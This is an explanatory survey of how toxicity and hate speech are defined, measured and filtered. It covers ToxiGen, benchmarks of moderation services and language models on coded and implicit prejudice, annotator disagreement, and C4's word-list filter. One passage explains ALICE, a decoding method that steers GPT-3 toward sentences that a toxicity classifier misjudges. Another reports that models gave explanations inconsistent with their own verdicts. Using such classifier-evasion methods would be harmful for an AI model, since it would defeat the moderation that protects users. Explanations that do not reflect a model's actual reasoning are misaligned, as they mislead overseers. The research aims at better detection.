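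Collecting implicit toxicity from websites is slow because keyword searches don't find it reliably. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had a language model write it instead. They wanted equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences about each of 13 minority groups, so that a classifier would not learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

1. They collected harmless sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit.
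2. They gave some of these sentences to GPT-3, read through what it wrote and added the best results to the collection. They repeated this until they had a harmless and a toxic set for every group, typically with 20 to 50 sentences in each.
3. They drew five sentences at random from one set, arranged them as a list and ended the list with an empty bullet point. GPT-3 continued the list with a new sentence in the same style.
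4. They labelled the new sentence toxic or harmless according to the set from which the examples came.

The result was 274,186 sentences, 98.2% of them free of listed swearwords and slurs. GPT-3 wrote 260,012 of them in the ordinary way. For the other 14,174, Hartvigsen and colleagues used a method called ALICE, which steers the model towards sentences that a toxicity classifier will misjudge. It scores each possible next word by

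0.5 log *p* + 0.5 log *c*

where *p* is the probability that GPT-3 gives the word and *c* is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label for the sentence so far. After toxic examples the wrong label is "harmless", and after harmless examples it is "toxic".

Suppose the examples are toxic and GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 0.4 and another 0.2. The classifier gives the sentence a 0.1 probability of being harmless with the first word and 0.6 with the second. Since the two weights are equal, ALICE ranks the words by the product of *p* and *c*. The products are 0.04 and 0.12, so it ranks the second word higher, even though GPT-3 alone would rank the first higher.

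To check the results, the researchers had three crowd workers rate each of 792 sentences for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted a sentence as toxic if it scored above 3. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46, and all three workers agreed on 55% of the sentences. For 90.5% of the sentences, a majority of the workers thought a human had written them.

A larger check of 8,960 sentences found that many of the automatic "toxic" labels were wrong. Workers considered only 58% of the sentences that GPT-3 wrote in the ordinary way after toxic examples to be toxic, and 67% of those written with ALICE. The "harmless" labels were much more accurate, at 90% and 93% respectively. If these rates hold for the whole dataset, about two in five of its "toxic" sentences are not toxic by the workers' standards. The 94.5% in the paper's abstract is the share of sentences already judged toxic that workers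 also considered hate speech, not the accuracy of these labels.

The workers made mistakes too. They passed a sentence thanking "MGTOW" for its support, probably because they did not know that MGTOW is a misogynistic movement. Despite the errors, training on ToxiGen improved two existing classifiers on three datasets of human-written posts. The researchers also released a second set of labels, from a classifier trained on the 8,960 human judgements.

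### Toxicity without intent

A speaker can imply something demeaning without intending to. Someone who tells an Asian classmate that she must be good at maths may intend a compliment, and a man who says women need protection may think he is being kind. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore asked separately whether a sentence was harmful, whether its author seemed to intend harm, and whether it expressed a positive stereotype.

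They also asked the workers how harmful each sentence would be if a person had written it, and if an AI system had. The average ratings did not differ significantly. GPT-3 presumably had no intent to hurt anyone, so these workers seem to have judged harm mainly by what the sentence conveyed. An intent-based definition would be hard to apply to such sentences, because annotators would have to either label them all non-toxic or imagine a human author and guess at that person's intent.

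Many people hide prejudice deliberately. ElSherief and colleagues note that hate groups use coded language so they can avoid filters and deny what they meant. A definition based on implication covers prejudiced statements whether the speaker was careless or hid the prejudice on purpose.

### How well current systems detect it

Conventional moderation services have performed poorly on coded terms. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese neologisms, which are new words or new meanings of old ones. For example, "Android" can be an insult for people of low status, in contrast to owners of Apple phones, and "country girl" can be a derogatory term for feminists. In a pilot, widely used services including Perspective detected fewer than 20% of 50 sentences that used such terms. The table shows results from the main test of 490 toxic sentences.

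| System | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0% |
| Perspective API | 6% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 17% |
| Aliyun's service for user-generated content | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% |

The language models did far better, and newer ones generally beat older ones, presumably because their training data included more recent slang. Gemini's overall accuracy implies that it left unflagged about 97% of the 134 sentences in which a new term was harmless, so it was not simply flagging everything. It is no longer among the strongest models, so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

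Cui and colleagues also trained a small model to look up unfamiliar terms on the web. It detected 93%, slightly more than Gemini, but it had an advantage because its training sentences came from the same lexicon as the test. Without web search it still detected 88%, though sometimes for the wrong reason. For example, it correctly flagged a term that sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill" but explained it as an insult for emotionally detached people.

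These results are about coded vocabulary more than prejudice. The lexicon also covers sex, crime and politically sensitive topics, so a euphemism for sex counts as toxic. When the model labelled a sentence about "calcium tablets", a code for gay films, as non-toxic, the researchers recorded an error because distributing such films is illegal. Under a definition based on demeaning claims, the model's label would be correct.

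Recognising that a text is coded is a separate skill. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 0.77 at detecting whether a document contained coded language, and 0.84 when its instructions listed in detail the ways people encode meaning. Even with the list, it found only 62% of the individual coded expressions. These scores do not measure whether the model could distinguish hostile codes from innocent ones.

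Prejudice that depends on reasoning rather than vocabulary seems harder for models to detect. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested models on ElSherief and colleagues' tweets, with category definitions in the instructions. The models had to choose between explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. GPT-5-chat's average F1 across the three categories was 0.51, or 0.60 with 16 worked examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 and 0.63. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 7% of the dataset, scored 0.69.

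Llama's advantage over GPT-5 probably comes from learning in training how these annotators applied the labels, rather than from a better understanding of innuendo. A few worked examples are a less reliable way to teach the annotators' labeling. They raised GPT-5-chat's score on the three-way choice but lowered its score for sorting hateful tweets into the six finer categories from 0.58 to 0.40. The research assistants had rejected 15% of the crowd's implicit labels, so some of the model's "errors" on the three-way choice may be reasonable disagreements.

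Other recent tests also found that systems miss more when the hostility is indirect.

- *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All of them missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, though those of OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the rest.
- *Harm or Humor* (2026) tested models on humorous videos. GPT-5-Pro detected 74% of the explicitly harmful ones and 61% of the implicit ones. The best model on implicit harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 67%.
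- *SoftHateBench* (2026) used hostile arguments written to comply with platforms' rules, and concluded that current moderation systems fail to detect them.

A moderator can therefore expect a good recent language model to catch most well-known coded insults, but should not rely on it to catch subtler prejudice. None of these tests included the newest models, so it is unclear how much those models have narrowed the gap.

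### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the implied claim exists only in the reader's mind. In a tweet from ElSherief and colleagues' dataset, the writer predicts that white people will soon no longer be a majority anywhere. An annotator took it to imply that minorities want to take over the world, while GPT-2 generated the claim that white people had been driven out of the country. Neither claim appears in the tweet, and a demographer could make the same prediction without hostility.

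Requiring annotators to write out the implied claim is a good partial reply. It gives other people something specific to dispute, though it doesn't prove the annotators right. They can ask, for example, whether the text would still make sense without the claim. The Star Trek joke wouldn't make sense without it, so the inference is hard to deny. The prediction about white people could still be read without the implied claim, so a moderator needs further evidence, such as the account's other posts.

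Written explanations are less reliable when a model produces them. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to give reasons for calling texts toxic. The reasons sounded plausible, but when asked whether each one was enough to justify the verdict, the models often gave answers inconsistent with them. A moderator can still assess the argument in such an explanation, but should not assume that it is why the model flagged the text.

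Whether a coded term counts as toxic depends on whether enough people share its hostile meaning. Cui and colleagues accepted a term only if the first page of Google results showed a toxic use. They had Qwen3-Max read the results and then reviewed its decisions themselves. This protects people from accusations based on one annotator's private theory about a word, but it will miss new codes and those that a small group keeps to itself. Experts can help identify these. In *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, experts looked at examples of a word in use before deciding whether it belonged to a group's private vocabulary.

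Evidence that people share a hostile meaning for "Android" shows only that a writer could have intended it. Most people who write the word are talking about phones, so the rest of the sentence has to show that the hostile meaning applies.

Annotators seem to agree less about implicit toxicity, as the crowd workers' failure with the six categories shows. Some disagreement comes from ignorance, which training or expert knowledge can reduce. For example, annotators who learn what MGTOW is may well change their minds about the thank-you message. Other disagreements remain even when everyone knows the facts. The trained assistants still had a kappa of only about 0.6, so a platform that automatically removes implicitly toxic posts will often remove posts that a competent moderator would have kept.

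More seriously, the definition may also cover true statements and political opinions. ElSherief and colleagues list the headline "three Muslims convicted" among the hateful tweets their classifier missed. The headline may have been accurate, and its writer may have mentioned religion either to suggest that Muslims are criminals or because it was relevant to the case. A *ToxiFrench* annotator wondered whether a view on immigration was "objectively toxic or simply a viewpoint I reject".

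A rule can reduce this problem by requiring a demeaning claim about the group as a whole. Wiegand and colleagues suggest looking for generalisations, such as what a group "always" does, rather than reports of particular events. A later paper by Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, contrasts "Muslims contaminate our planet" with "Muslims despise terrorism". Both are negative sentences about Muslims, but only the first demeans them.

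Such a rule would allow someone to argue for lower immigration because of housing costs, but not for excluding non-white immigrants in particular. The definition would still not be politically neutral, because people who believe a stereotype will regard it as a fact, and a platform that removes it is taking a side. The platform may well be justified in doing so, but it should admit that it is taking one.

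A broad rule can also silence people who object to prejudice. Wiegand and colleagues took 50 random tweets containing the words "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that 76% were written by people who were reporting the claim and clearly opposed it. A system that flagged every such tweet would be wrong about three times out of four. ElSherief and colleagues' classifier made a similar mistake by associating white grievance with any discussion of diversity.

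Under the policy in *Jagged Judges*, academic discussion, quotation for analysis and genuine questions are not inherently toxic. Hostile writers can disguise their posts as questions, so someone still has to decide which questions are genuine. Wiegand and colleagues suggest marking the abusive clause separately from the rest of the post. Annotators could then also record whether the writer endorses that clause, and a moderator could remove only the posts whose writers endorse it.

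### The seven sentences judged by implication

The table applies the stricter definition, on which a text must imply a demeaning claim without stating it in offensive words.

| Sentence | Implied demeaning claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mosquito bites | None | Not toxic |
| B. Black doctors | Black doctors are worse than other doctors | Toxic |
| C. Threat over the dishes | None | Not toxic |
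| D. "I am a gay man" | None | Not toxic |
| E. Reclaimed slur | None between members of the group | Not toxic |
| F. "You are a worthless idiot" | None, because it states the insult openly | Not covered |
| G. F quoted to condemn it | None, because the author rejects the insult | Not toxic |

Only sentence B meets the definition. Its writer states only a preference, but a preference about doctors normally reflects a judgment of how good or trustworthy they are. One annotator might write that B implies Black doctors are incompetent and another that it implies Black people are inferior, but both would label it toxic. The writer's sincerity doesn't affect the label, though it could under an intent-based definition.

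F shows why this definition is not enough on its own. A site that removed only implicit toxicity would delete B but leave up open insults, serious threats, and slurs from hostile outsiders. In practice, platforms and researchers combine this definition with one that covers explicit abuse.

D could become toxic if a straight man posted it to mock gay people, since he would then be using irony to insult them. Detectors may also flag it when it is sincere. The commercial services studied in *Lost in Moderation* often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, and ElSherief and colleagues' classifier made the same mistake.

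## How far the definitions agree on the same text

The table below compares the definitions' verdicts on the seven test sentences. "Depends" means that the verdict requires facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, who is reading it or what has happened between them.

| Sentence | Intent | Profanity | Reader effect | Implied prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mosquito bites | Not toxic | Toxic | Depends | Not toxic |
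| B. Black doctors | Depends | Not toxic | Depends | Toxic |
| C. Threat over the dishes | Depends | Not toxic | Depends | Not toxic |
| D. "I am a gay man" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| E. Reclaimed slur | Depends | Toxic | Depends | Not toxic |
| F. "You are a worthless idiot" | Depends | Not toxic | Toxic | Not covered |
| G. F quoted to condemn it | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

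Sentences D and G are non-toxic under all four definitions, and no sentence is toxic under all four. These sentences were chosen to show where the definitions differ. A post that combined a swearword with a stereotype and was meant to hurt would probably be toxic under every definition.

The profanity and implied-prejudice definitions differ most. Both can be applied from the text alone, but no sentence counts as toxic under both. The profanity definition covers casual swearing and slurs used in a friendly way, while the implied-prejudice definition covers politely worded prejudice.

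Definitions based on intent and profanity also disagree about casual swearing and about insults without swearwords, such as F. Definitions based on intent and implied prejudice disagree when someone sincerely holds a prejudice but doesn't wish to hurt anyone, as may be true of the writer of B. A reader-effect definition agrees with a profanity filter about A and E if the reader is Ruth, who dislikes coarse language, but not if the reader is Sam.

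### Several labels for the same comment

The most direct way to measure agreement is to have people judge the same text under several definitions. *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators do not treat "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as interchangeable, although researchers often do when they write instructions. Features of the definitions and the annotators' own characteristics explained much of the difference.

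*"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives counts for 3,481 Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments on political news. Five American crowd workers judged each comment under three definitions, and the majority decided each label. "Hateful" followed Davidson and colleagues' definition, which is partly about intent. "Toxic" followed Jigsaw's, which is about the effect on readers. "Offensive" meant hurtful, derogatory or obscene, which combines effect and profanity.

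The workers gave at least one of the three labels to 1,100 comments, and all three to only 263 of them.

| Pair of labels | Comments with both | Comments with either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and toxic | 622 | 1,043 | 60% |
| Hateful and toxic | 303 | 904 | 34% |
| Hateful and offensive | 307 | 959 | 32% |

A site that removed every comment labelled toxic would leave up a quarter of the hateful comments, and most of the comments it removed would not be hateful.

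These percentages don't apply to ordinary comments, because the sample deliberately included many that classifiers had scored as harmful. Some of the mismatch is noise, since two votes by five people can differ even when the question is the same. But the same workers answered all three questions about a comment, which may have made the answers more alike than if a separate group had answered each question.

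In *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 823 of these comments for features such as tone, target and sarcasm to see what set the labels apart. Name-calling and insults made all three labels more likely. Comments that workers labelled only as toxic were more often sarcastic or threatening, while those labelled only as offensive were more often aggressive and less often sarcastic. Jigsaw's definition mentions neither sarcasm nor threats, so workers were relying on their own idea of what would make a reader leave.

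The strongest predictor of each label was how often the five workers who judged a comment used that label in general. Two datasets with the same definition could therefore differ considerably just because different people labelled them.

### Offence, intent and stereotype as separate questions

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and had three workers answer separate questions about each one. The workers judged whether the post could offend anyone, whether its writer seemed to intend offence, and whether it was lewd. If the post might be offensive, they also recorded whether it referred to a group and what it implied about that group.

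Some posts meet one definition of toxic speech but not another. In one, the writer complains of being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names. Annotators judged the post offensive but not intended to offend, and said it implies that Koreans have weird names. Another post uses a swearword to praise a music video, and annotators judged it not offensive, not intended to offend and not lewd.

Workers marked a post as offensive in 44.8% of judgements, as intended to offend in 43.4% and as lewd in 7.9%. The first two figures are close, but workers may not have chosen the same posts for both. With so few lewd judgements, at least 82% of the judgements of offensiveness must have concerned posts that were not marked as lewd. Lewdness here means sexual content, so it is only loosely related to profanity.

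Workers agreed about intent almost as much as about offensiveness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 and 0.51, respectively). This is mildly encouraging for definitions based on the intent a reader would infer. But each worker answered both questions in one sitting, and someone who finds a post offensive may assume its author meant it to be.

Workers answered the questions about groups and stereotypes only if they thought the post might be offensive. The dataset therefore can't show how often a post implies a stereotype without offending the people who label it. A reader-effect definition and one based on implied prejudice would differ most on such posts.

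### The same label in different datasets

Most researchers take an existing dataset and assume that it defines "hate speech" or "toxicity" the same way other datasets do, rather than collecting several labels for each text. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) tested this assumption on six English datasets in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*.

They used fastText, a tool that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. They averaged the lists for the words in each message, then averaged the messages in each class. This gave one list, or vector, for each class in each dataset. The cosine distance between two classes with vectors *u* and *v* is

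1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

and a small distance means that the classes use similar vocabulary.

Some similar labels were close together. The hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was closest to "identity hate" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, followed by hate speech in HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants. It was further from the hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's dataset of racist and sexist tweets. The sexist tweets in that dataset were closer to Jigsaw's general "toxic" class than to the misogynous tweets in another dataset. Jigsaw's "toxic" label was not close to the "aggression" label in TRAC, a collection of Facebook posts, although both are meant as umbrella terms.

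Fortuna and colleagues conclude that researchers use many different definitions for equivalent concepts. This is probably right, but average vocabulary is indirect evidence for it. Two teams with the same definition would get different averages if one searched for tweets about immigration and the other for tweets about women. Jigsaw's classes mostly had similar averages, but that may be as much because the comments came from Wikipedia as because they were toxic.

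Jigsaw's scheme for labelling Wikipedia comments treats obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as subtypes of toxicity, but 317 comments are labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", and 301 are labelled "insult" but not "toxic". Fortuna and colleagues count these as inconsistencies. The labels may still be correct under Jigsaw's own definition, because an obscene comment that would drive nobody away is not toxic. In that case, the mistake was to treat profanity as a subtype of toxicity, which Jigsaw defines by a comment's effect on readers.

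Fortuna and colleagues measured how well the toxicity classifier in Jigsaw's Perspective separated each class in the datasets from harmless messages. F1 was highest for toxic and offensive messages, lower for obscenity, insults, misogyny and hate speech, and lowest for aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats. Perspective did better on Davidson and colleagues' tweets than on Jigsaw's own Wikipedia comments.

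That last result is weak evidence about definitions, because F1 depends heavily on how common the positive class is. If a share *p* of the messages is positive, a system that flags everything has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Such a system would score 0.91 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, about 83% of which are hateful or offensive, but only 0.18 on the Wikipedia comments, about 10% of which have any harmful label.

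The comparison of hate speech in two Twitter datasets is more reliable. Perspective had a higher F1 on Davidson and colleagues' hate speech class than on HatEval, even though hateful tweets made up only about a quarter of the tweets used for that class and 42% of HatEval. Either the two teams meant different things by hate speech, or Davidson and colleagues' tweets were easier for Perspective to classify because they had been collected with a list of hateful terms.

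Researchers also disagree about how the concepts relate. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 papers and found several contradictions. For example, Fortuna and colleagues describe toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while a paper that merges more than 40 datasets treats offensive speech as a type of toxicity.

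### New labels for old texts

In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) relabelled existing texts to compare definitions on the same material. American crowd workers labelled 1,000 texts from Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the Wikipedia comments and TRAC, in batches of 200. The examples in the guidelines stayed the same, but the term and its definition changed. Workers looked for toxic, abusive, offensive or hateful language, or for any of the four.

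Agreement among workers was low and varied from batch to batch. Using a dataset's original definition did not improve it, and workers who judged tweets from the hate speech set agreed more consistently about toxicity than about hate speech. One text that divided workers on toxicity was a sarcastic reply to someone who had apparently said that a woman's place is in the kitchen.

The researchers then trained a separate BERT classifier on each dataset's original labels and compared its predictions with both the original and the new labels. The table shows the accuracy of two of these classifiers, each tested on texts from the same source as its training data.

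| Labels used for the test | Davidson hate speech | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Hateful | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Offensive | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Abusive | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Any of the four | 0.76 | 0.83 |

In the Wikipedia column, the classifier matched the broad new labels better than the narrow ones, roughly as expected, because it had learned a broad category.

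More worryingly, the other column shows that accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.64 even though the new workers judged the tweets by essentially the same definition as Davidson and colleagues. The classifier had been trained to find hate speech, but it matched the new toxicity labels better than the new hate speech labels. Changing the annotators can evidently matter as much as changing the definition, at least when the definition is this short. However, the test used only a few hundred tweets, and crowd work of this kind is noisy.

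### Finding out which definition a classifier has learned

A classifier's scores may follow a different definition from the one in its documentation. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 29 tests that can reveal the difference, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain different expressions of hate. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants".

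Most of the 3,728 test cases come from templates into which the researchers inserted the names of seven groups in turn. Ten trained annotators checked the labels and agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.93). The researchers left out humour and other disputed material, so the tests cover only clear cases of hate speech against protected groups.

They tested Perspective, two BERT models, and a commercial moderation service called SiftNinja. The next table shows how often each system was right on the six tests that closely resemble sentences from the table at the start of this section. The correct answer is "hateful" for implied derogation and "not hateful" for the rest.

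| Test | Similar sentence | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | A | 99% and 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Implied derogation | B | 71% and 61% | 85% | 0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | D | 21% and 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slur | E | 40% and 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Abuse of an individual | F | 28% and 55% | 85% | 100% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | G | 27% and 33% | 16% | 80% |

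All of the systems let ordinary swearing through, so none had learned a definition based purely on profanity. This seems to conflict with the very high toxicity scores that Perspective gave to harmless sentences with swearwords. The researchers probably used Perspective's identity attack score instead, which is closer to hate speech.

Perspective appears to have learned to flag hostile words near the name of a group. That rule catches insults to groups but not to individuals, and it ignores whether the writer agrees with the hostile words. Perspective therefore flagged most posts that quoted hate to condemn it, and 96% of statements such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. One of the BERT models was cruder, flagging about four in five neutral mentions of a group.

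SiftNinja looks accurate in much of the table only because it flagged so little. It caught 8% of open declarations of hatred, but flagged 81% of reclaimed slurs and half of the slurs used hatefully. Matching text against a short list of slurs would give about the same results.

The 85% for implied derogation is inflated because the examples include statements much blunter than the remark about Black doctors, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo.

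All of these systems are now old, and their results are useful mainly to demonstrate the method. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages but dropped the reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so it cannot show how a system would treat sentence E.

### Definitions given to language models

Users can write any definition they like into a large language model's prompt. In an early test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same definitions of "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as the crowd workers, and it agreed with the majority about 80% of the time. Always answering "no" would have done about as well, since most comments had none of the labels. The model also treated hateful and offensive comments as subsets of toxic ones, whereas the workers had labelled 240 comments offensive but not toxic.

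*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports a much larger test of nine models released between 2023 and early 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, first with only the category's name, then with the dataset's own definition, and then with definitions taken from elsewhere.

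In the table, accuracy is agreement with the dataset's labels. Bias, in percentage points, is the share of texts the models flagged minus the share the dataset counts as positive, with the matching definition as the reference.

| Definition in the prompt | Breadth | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Varies | 82.0% | Reference |
| Hate speech (Davidson and colleagues) | Narrow | 78.5% | −12.1 |
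| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | Narrow | 82.6% | −7.2 |
| Toxicity in games (GameTox) | Medium | 79.6% | +0.5 |
| Offensive language (OLID) | Medium | 81.9% | +5.1 |
| Toxicity (Jigsaw) | Broad | 81.1% | +8.8 |
| Toxicity in game chat (CONDA) | Broad | 76.4% | +13.1 |

The definition clearly affected what the models flagged. They flagged too little with the two narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, and too much with the two broad ones. The amount flagged differed by 25 points between the extremes, but accuracy varied by only about 6. Someone who checked only accuracy could easily miss that changing the definition had changed which texts the filter removed.

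The models' confidence ratings would not have revealed the problem either. When prompted to rate their confidence, the models averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, and the highest average came under one of the mismatched definitions. This is reasonable in a sense, because a model can have high confidence that a text fits the definition in its prompt even when the user has chosen the wrong definition.

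#### How far the models' own ideas persisted

The matching definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Casanova and colleagues found that the models corrected 34.8% of their initial mistakes across all prompts, including those with worked examples and those optimised automatically. The models corrected 20.8% of the mistakes they had made with more than 90% confidence. In a separate test, they corrected 18.7% of their mistakes after the researchers added examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider.

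The models also differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers, and size did not reliably predict this. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44% of its mistakes, while Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, corrected 28%. Under Davidson and colleagues' definition, Mistral Small corrected 74% of its mistakes but also changed 21% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a text toxic, hateful and so on, then calculated how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (partial correlation 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Whether a model had memorised texts from the dataset made no such difference.

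The researchers take the persistent mistakes as a sign that training gives models a concept of toxicity that a prompt only partly overrides. This is plausible, but they also mention that the labels could be responsible. A "mistake" here is a disagreement with the dataset's labels, and annotators don't always follow the definition. In the relabelling experiment, new workers given the same definition of hate speech produced quite different labels. A model that followed the written definition perfectly would make many "mistakes" on such data, and no prompt should correct them. Labels that depart from the definition may also explain why one mismatched definition did slightly better than the matching ones.

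Casanova and colleagues also report that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, with accuracy varying by 17 points across definitions and 5 points across models. The 17-point figure seems to come from a single dataset, the Fox News comments, where accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4%. Averaged over the datasets, the best and worst definitions differed by about 6 points, so definition and model look about equally important.

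The newest of the nine models is almost two years old, and current models may follow definitions more closely. But Claude Haiku 5.5's extra flags in Yue and Vance's study showed that current models still don't follow definitions exactly as people do.

### Whether researchers should settle on one definition

So many mismatches make a common standard look attractive. Fortuna and colleagues want researchers to write clear, distinctive definitions and stop inventing new categories for old concepts. Pachinger and colleagues ask for exact working definitions and lists of datasets with compatible labels.

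Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, disagree with the goal of a single standard. They surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 71 borrowed an earlier definition, 41 stated their own and 23 gave none. They argue that every definition is what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberate simplification that emphasizes some features and leaves out others. A definition built around slurs, for example, will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories told in coded language. On this view, no definition can capture all hate speech, so researchers should explain the values and purposes behind their choice instead of forcing a consensus.

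The argument that each definition is valid in its own context is partly convincing. A children's game and a researcher studying conspiracy theories need different filters, and a compromise would serve both badly. But accepting the argument makes it hard to call any dataset simply bad, or to compare results at all. The 23 datasets without a definition would be a problem either way.

Labelling profanity, apparent hostility, effect on readers and implied prejudice separately would meet much of both demands, because later users could combine the labels to suit their own definition. Wang and colleagues found only seven datasets with several independent sets of labels, compared with 34 that just label texts as harmful or harmless. Separate labels cost more to collect. They would not remove disagreements between annotators, but researchers could at least tell whether two people disagree about a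 text or about what "toxic" means.

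## What each definition removes from training data

Developers who filter pretraining data usually adopt the definition of toxicity built into an existing word list or classifier rather than choosing one first. Researchers tend to discover filtering mistakes only by comparing the filtered text with the original, because nobody complains about a web page missing from a training set the way a commenter might complain to a moderator about a wrongly deleted comment.

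### The C4 word list

The best-known example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google engineers built to train a language model called T5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how the engineers started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped very short pages, pages with placeholder text and pages that a program did not recognise as English. They also applied a pure profanity definition to whole pages, dropping any page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

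Engineers at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, wrote the list to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. It has over 400 entries, including "porn", "sex" and several slurs. A long, cautious list suits that purpose because a false alarm removes only one suggestion, but when the same list is used to filter C4, a false alarm removes an entire page.

In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about why they used the list anyway. None of the nine engineers was responsible for the quality of the data, and they did not feel able to decide what counts as acceptable web content. Google also would not have let them publish their own list. They adopted the public list without changes, partly to keep their own opinions out of the dataset, and the creator called this "the best bad option". But the list already contained opinions about what a photo search should suggest.

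Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. The version without the filter has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words), and the version with it has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The filter removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the pages that stayed, as expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page.

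Developers still use the list, though not always in the same way. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used its German and English versions to filter German web pages for ELMOD, a small language model that runs on phones. They removed a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list. This rule is more lenient overall than C4's, but it is stricter on short texts than on long ones. It keeps a 5,000-word article with five swearwords, which C4's rule would remove, but still removes a 100-word page with one.

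### What the removed pages contained

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed from C4 and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but there were also clusters about medicine, religion, law, politics, gaming and infant care.

The 31% is approximate because the researchers classified clusters rather than individual pages. Some of the other 69% was removed as intended, since C4's creators also wanted to exclude hateful and obscene text. But removing a page about breastfeeding or sexual health is a mistake under every definition except the profanity one.

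The researchers also tested whether the list removed pages about some groups more often than others. They searched for 22 kinds of identity words, such as "Muslim", "gay" and "woman", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning an identity (*m*) and being removed (*r*):

log [ *P*(*m*, *r*) / ( *P*(*m*) *P*(*r*) ) ]

The score is zero if the list removes pages that mention an identity at the same rate as pages in general, and log 2 if it removes them at twice that rate. Words for sexual orientations scored highest, including "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian" and "gay". Words for racial and ethnic groups scored lower.

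Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is so small that either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Most of the pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

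### Whose English the list removed

The list also removed pages in some dialects much more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with the model that Sap and colleagues had used on tweets, and assigned the page to the most probable of four categories. The table shows the removal rates and how many of 1,000 pages in each dialect would remain.

| Dialect | Removed | Left of 1,000 pages |
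|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% | 580 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 680 |
| Other | 7.2% | 928 |
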